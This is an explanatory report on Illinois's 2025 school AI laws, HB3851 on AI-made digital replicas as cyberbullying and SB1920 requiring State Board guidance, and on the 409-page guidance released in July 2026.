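Edly-Allen is also one of the Senate sponsors of HB2696, Stava's bill on covered information, but there is no sign that it deals with AI.

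## The 2025 laws on cyberbullying and State Board guidance

Unlike the bills on grading and biometrics, HB3851 became law with Edly-Allen as a sponsor. It extends the School Code's rules on bullying to AI-made imitations of real people. Gov. JB Pritzker signed it on 15 August 2025, the same day as SB1920, which requires the State Board to write guidance on AI for schools. Edly-Allen voted for SB1920 in committee but did not sponsor it.

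### Digital replicas in the bullying rules

Illinois already had a broad definition of bullying. The conduct must be "severe or pervasive" and directed at one or more students. It must also have, or be reasonably likely to have, at least one of four effects:

- putting a student in reasonable fear of harm to their person or property;
- substantially harming a student's physical or mental health;
- substantially interfering with a student's academic performance;
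- substantially interfering with a student's ability to take part in what the school offers.

Cyberbullying is bullying through technology. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0338* (enacted from HB3851) extends the term, starting in the 2026-2027 school year, to include posting or distributing an "unauthorized digital replica" electronically if doing so creates any of the four effects. A replica is unauthorized if the person it depicts did not consent to its use. The Act also adds sexually explicit images, real or fake, to its examples of what bullying can involve.

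HB3851 takes its definition of a digital replica from the Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, apparently one of the House bills on AI fakes that Edly-Allen supported in the previous term. It also uses that law's definition of AI, but its rule on replicas doesn't mention AI, so the rule would probably cover a convincing fake that a student made by hand in ordinary editing software.

The School Code already covered posting any "material" online if it had one of the four effects, and a fake nude of a classmate would easily have qualified. The new sentence therefore changes less than it appears to. It mainly makes clear that fakes count and adds them to every school's written policy.

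Yang Rohr's original bill counted the posting of any digital replica as cyberbullying, with no mention of consent or harm, according to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3851* (2025). Read literally, that would have included a history project with an AI-made video of Abraham Lincoln. Senate amendments added both conditions in May 2025, which would exclude the Lincoln video because it harms no student, even though Lincoln can't consent.

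Sen. Meg Loughran Cappel, who led the bill in the Senate, has described the law too broadly. Her statement *Loughran Cappel law cracks down on cyberbullying via AI* says that using another student's photo to depict them offensively without permission is cyberbullying. The Act also requires the conduct to be severe or pervasive, and a single mildly insulting picture probably would not be. She is right that classroom uses of AI with consent aren't bullying.

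The new rule covers posting and distribution but not creation, so it doesn't apply to a student who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on a phone. It also protects only students. A fake video of a teacher might break other school rules, but it isn't bullying under this part of the Code unless it also targets a student.

### What schools must do

The bullying rules apply to school districts, charter schools and non-religious private schools. Each must have a policy that includes the state's definition of bullying, so each policy now needs the language on replicas. Schools must review their policies every two years and file them with the State Board. The Act took effect on 1 July 2026 and sets no separate deadline for updating the policies.

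Most of a school's duties after a report of bullying predate HB3851. When administrators learn that students are involved in a fake image, they have 24 hours to inform the parents of every student involved, including the one who allegedly posted it. The school must make reasonable efforts to finish its investigation within 10 school days, offer the parents a meeting and tell the victim about services such as counseling. It must accept anonymous reports but can't impose formal discipline based only on an anonymous report.

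Students will presumably make many of these images at home. If a student uses a private device away from school, the rules apply only when the bullying substantially disrupts education or the running of the school, and only after a teacher or administrator receives a report. Schools don't have to monitor students' accounts. The rules might not cover a fake that circulates in a group chat of five friends, even if it badly hurts the girl it depicts, because her school could decide that one student's distress had not disrupted the school.

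The Act sets no punishment and doesn't require a school to get an image taken down. A policy must list possible interventions, which may include counseling and "restorative measures", meaning alternatives to suspension and expulsion. Victims can still go to the police or sue under other laws.

The State Board's main sanction is to publicize a school's failure to file a policy. It first requests the policy in writing, and after 14 days it announces the failure on its website. Schools must also report verified bullying cases to the Board every year through 2030-2031. The Act doesn't require them to identify the cases that involve AI, so the figures may never show how common those cases are.

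### Edly-Allen's role in HB3851

Loughran Cappel was the bill's chief sponsor in the Senate. The House passed the bill 116 to 0 in April 2025, and the Senate passed it with amendments 57 to 0 on 30 May, two weeks after a committee adopted them. Edly-Allen became the bill's only alternate chief co-sponsor on the day of the Senate vote, and the official record lists her signature after the vote. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 31 May with no votes against.

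Edly-Allen did not speak in the Senate debate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2025) records only two speakers on the bill, Loughran Cappel and Sen. Sue Rezin, a Republican. Rezin supported it but called it "just a very small first step" and asked for a wider discussion of how to protect minors online. Loughran Cappel agreed.

As with SB2909, Edly-Allen joined HB3851 too late to have shaped its text as a sponsor, though this time she took the higher sponsor rank. The bill hardly needed her support by then. It had Republican sponsors in both chambers, whereas the 15 sponsors of HB299, the version that died in January 2025, were all Democrats, according to the bill-tracking page for *HB0299*.

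Her name is also on SR5, a Senate resolution on online safety education. A resolution of one chamber can express a view or make a request, but it can't amend the School Code, so SR5 gives schools no new duty on AI.

SB1920 amended the Code's recommended topics for Internet safety lessons, which districts have had to teach every year in grades 3 to 12 since the 2009-2010 school year. The topic on recognizing and reporting online harassment now covers AI-made "false representations of individuals", including sexually explicit ones. Because the topics are only recommendations, a district can still teach the unit without mentioning AI.

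### From statewide standards to guidance

SB1920 began as a bill on American Sign Language, which Sen. Doris Turner filed in February 2025. The more ambitious proposals on AI in schools, Loughran Cappel's SB1556 and HB2503 in the House, would have created an advisory board and statewide standards.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1556*, the State Board and the advisory board would have set standards for the safety, transparency, data privacy and educational quality of any AI that schools might use. They would also have produced guidance. Districts would have had to include AI use by students, teachers and the district itself in their annual technology reports.

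SB1556 stalled in April. On 14 May, Rep. Laura Faver Dias, who had taken over SB1920 in the House two weeks earlier, filed an amendment that replaced the whole bill. The new text covered AI guidance, sign language, topics for Internet safety lessons, and disclosure of how the state evaluates its tests for teachers. Faver Dias told WAND that teachers kept raising AI as a concern and that "we need the state to step in".

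SB1920 kept the state guidance but dropped the standards and the reporting. It also replaced the advisory board with a council that the state superintendent may choose to convene, which would include AI experts and at least two practicing classroom teachers.

The standards were probably the biggest loss, because they could have let the State Board set a minimum level of privacy or accuracy for a tutoring chatbot. Each district has to judge the product for itself instead, and a small district may have nobody qualified to do so. The loss of reporting matters too, because the state can't easily tell whether its advice works if it doesn't know how schools use AI. Cost may have been one reason for the narrowing, since SB1556 carried a warning that the state might have to reimburse districts for its mandates.

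The House passed the new SB1920 by 74 votes to 34, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1920* (2025). The bill covered four subjects by then, so the 34 votes against it are weak evidence of opposition to AI guidance.

Edly-Allen voted yes when the Senate Education Committee endorsed the House amendment 14 to 0 on 27 May, according to the roll call in the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1920* (2025). The full Senate accepted it 56 to 0 four days later, so she either voted yes or didn't vote on the floor. She did not co-sponsor SB1920, although Martwick and Canty, who led school AI bills in 2026, both did.

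An earlier law, HB3563 of 2023, created a state task force on generative AI (AI that produces text and images). Its duties included recommending model policies on students' use of the technology in class, but it could not require schools to adopt them. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Artificial Intelligence* page credits the proposal to Sen. Robert Peters. Edly-Allen did not lead the proposal, and it is unclear whether she cosponsored it.

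### What the guidance had to cover

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0399*, the enacted text of SB1920, gave the State Board until 1 July 2026 to publish guidance on at least nine topics:

- basic AI concepts, such as machine learning;
- specific uses of AI in districts, schools and classrooms that preserve the human relationships teaching depends on;
- how to evaluate and address bias, privacy, transparency and risk;
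- the effect of AI on student data, and the state and federal privacy laws that apply;
- how to teach students about AI and its responsible use;
- how to make AI applications that suit students' ages available to all of them;
- how to support groups such as English learners and students with disabilities;
- the effects AI may have in schools, such as bias against those groups;
- the help available to districts.

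The list leans toward adoption. It includes how to make AI available to every student, but not when a school should do without it or what to offer a family that objects, which was the main concern of SB3735. It also doesn't mention cheating, except perhaps under responsible use. *Illinois State Board of Education issues AI guidance* (Hancock, 2026) reported that the law came amid growing concern about students using ChatGPT to do research and even write their essays.

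### The State Board's 409 pages

The State Board released the guidance on 9 July 2026, eight days late. In March it had released a shorter document about students with individualized education programs, the plans that federal law requires for students in special education. According to F3 Law's *Illinois K-12 AI Guidelines* (2026), the Board told districts in that document that they "must" review or revise their AI policies to avoid violating those students' rights.

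The July guidance is much longer, at 409 pages, and less demanding. The Illinois State Board of Education's *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026) states that the guidance creates no statewide mandates for AI in classrooms. A panel of advisers from education, technology and public policy contributed to the guidance.

The guidance presents AI as a way to inform teaching and says professional judgment and human oversight are essential. State Superintendent Tony Sanders described AI as a tool and "not a replacement for the relationships that ground teaching and learning". One section suggests questions for teachers choosing a product, including what they would do if AI were unavailable tomorrow and whether that would be better for the learning goal. Teachers who answer honestly might often decide against the product.

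The advice is firmer on decisions with serious consequences. According to a passage quoted by McCarthy and Lecy, lawyers at Ancel Glink, AI should not independently determine special education eligibility, student discipline, teacher evaluations or hiring without "documented human review". A school that followed this would not suspend a student for cheating or posting a fake image merely because detection software had flagged the work or the image.

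Pritzker signed SB2909, which sets a stricter rule for teacher evaluations, the next day (Franczek, *New Artificial Intelligence Developments for Illinois Schools*, 2026). The guidance seems to allow AI to help determine an evaluation if a person reviews the result and documents the review. SB2909 bans AI ratings, so once the ban takes effect, a district that relied only on the guidance could break the law.

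The State Board lists student data privacy, security and legal compliance among the subjects its guidance covers. SB1920 required the guidance to discuss privacy statutes such as the Student Online Personal Protection Act. The guidance may help a district understand its existing duties to students, but it can't add limits on training AI like those in SB3735.

Academic integrity gets less attention in public accounts of the guidance. The State Board's summary does not mention cheating, though it does mention acceptable use policies, where a district would presumably set its rules on cheating. Bill Curtin, Illinois policy director of Teach Plus, an advocacy group that pushed for the guidance, defended leaving the problem to teachers. He told Hancock that students have always found ways to cheat and called it "a practice issue, not a policy one".

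Curtin is right that no state rule will stop a student from pasting an essay question into a chatbot. But whether students may use AI to outline an essay, and what happens to those who break the rules, are policy questions. If each teacher answers them alone, a student could work the same way in history and English but break the rules only in English.

Districts have to decide most of this themselves. The guidance gives them checklists, case studies and templates from other states and districts, which McCarthy and Lecy describe as starting points for three policies: a general district policy, one on acceptable use and one on informed use. It contains no single Illinois policy that a school board could adopt. SB416 would have made a policy compulsory, but SB1920 does not. The State Board has promised guidance for particular roles and free training during the 2026-2027 school year.

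According to a note in the State Board's guidance, staff used AI in the initial drafts, mostly ChatGPT and to a lesser extent Claude and Gemini. They also used AI to find links, make and edit figures, and suggest what a section might be missing. The note says they checked AI-generated information against non-AI sources.

Curtin praised the disclosure. He said people now wonder whether almost anything they read came from AI, and that being specific about its use "actually builds trust". The note is also a reasonable example for the disclosures that SB2909 will require in teacher evaluations.

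His defense addresses the State Board's honesty about how it produced the document, though, not the document's quality. Chatbots tend to write fluent, general prose and repeat themselves, so readers could complain that 409 pages that began as chatbot drafts are repetitive and thin. Hancock found some practical advice in them but called the text "dense with academic and education-related language". That is a problem for a teacher who has an afternoon to decide whether a class may use ChatGPT. The shorter guidance for particular roles may be more useful.
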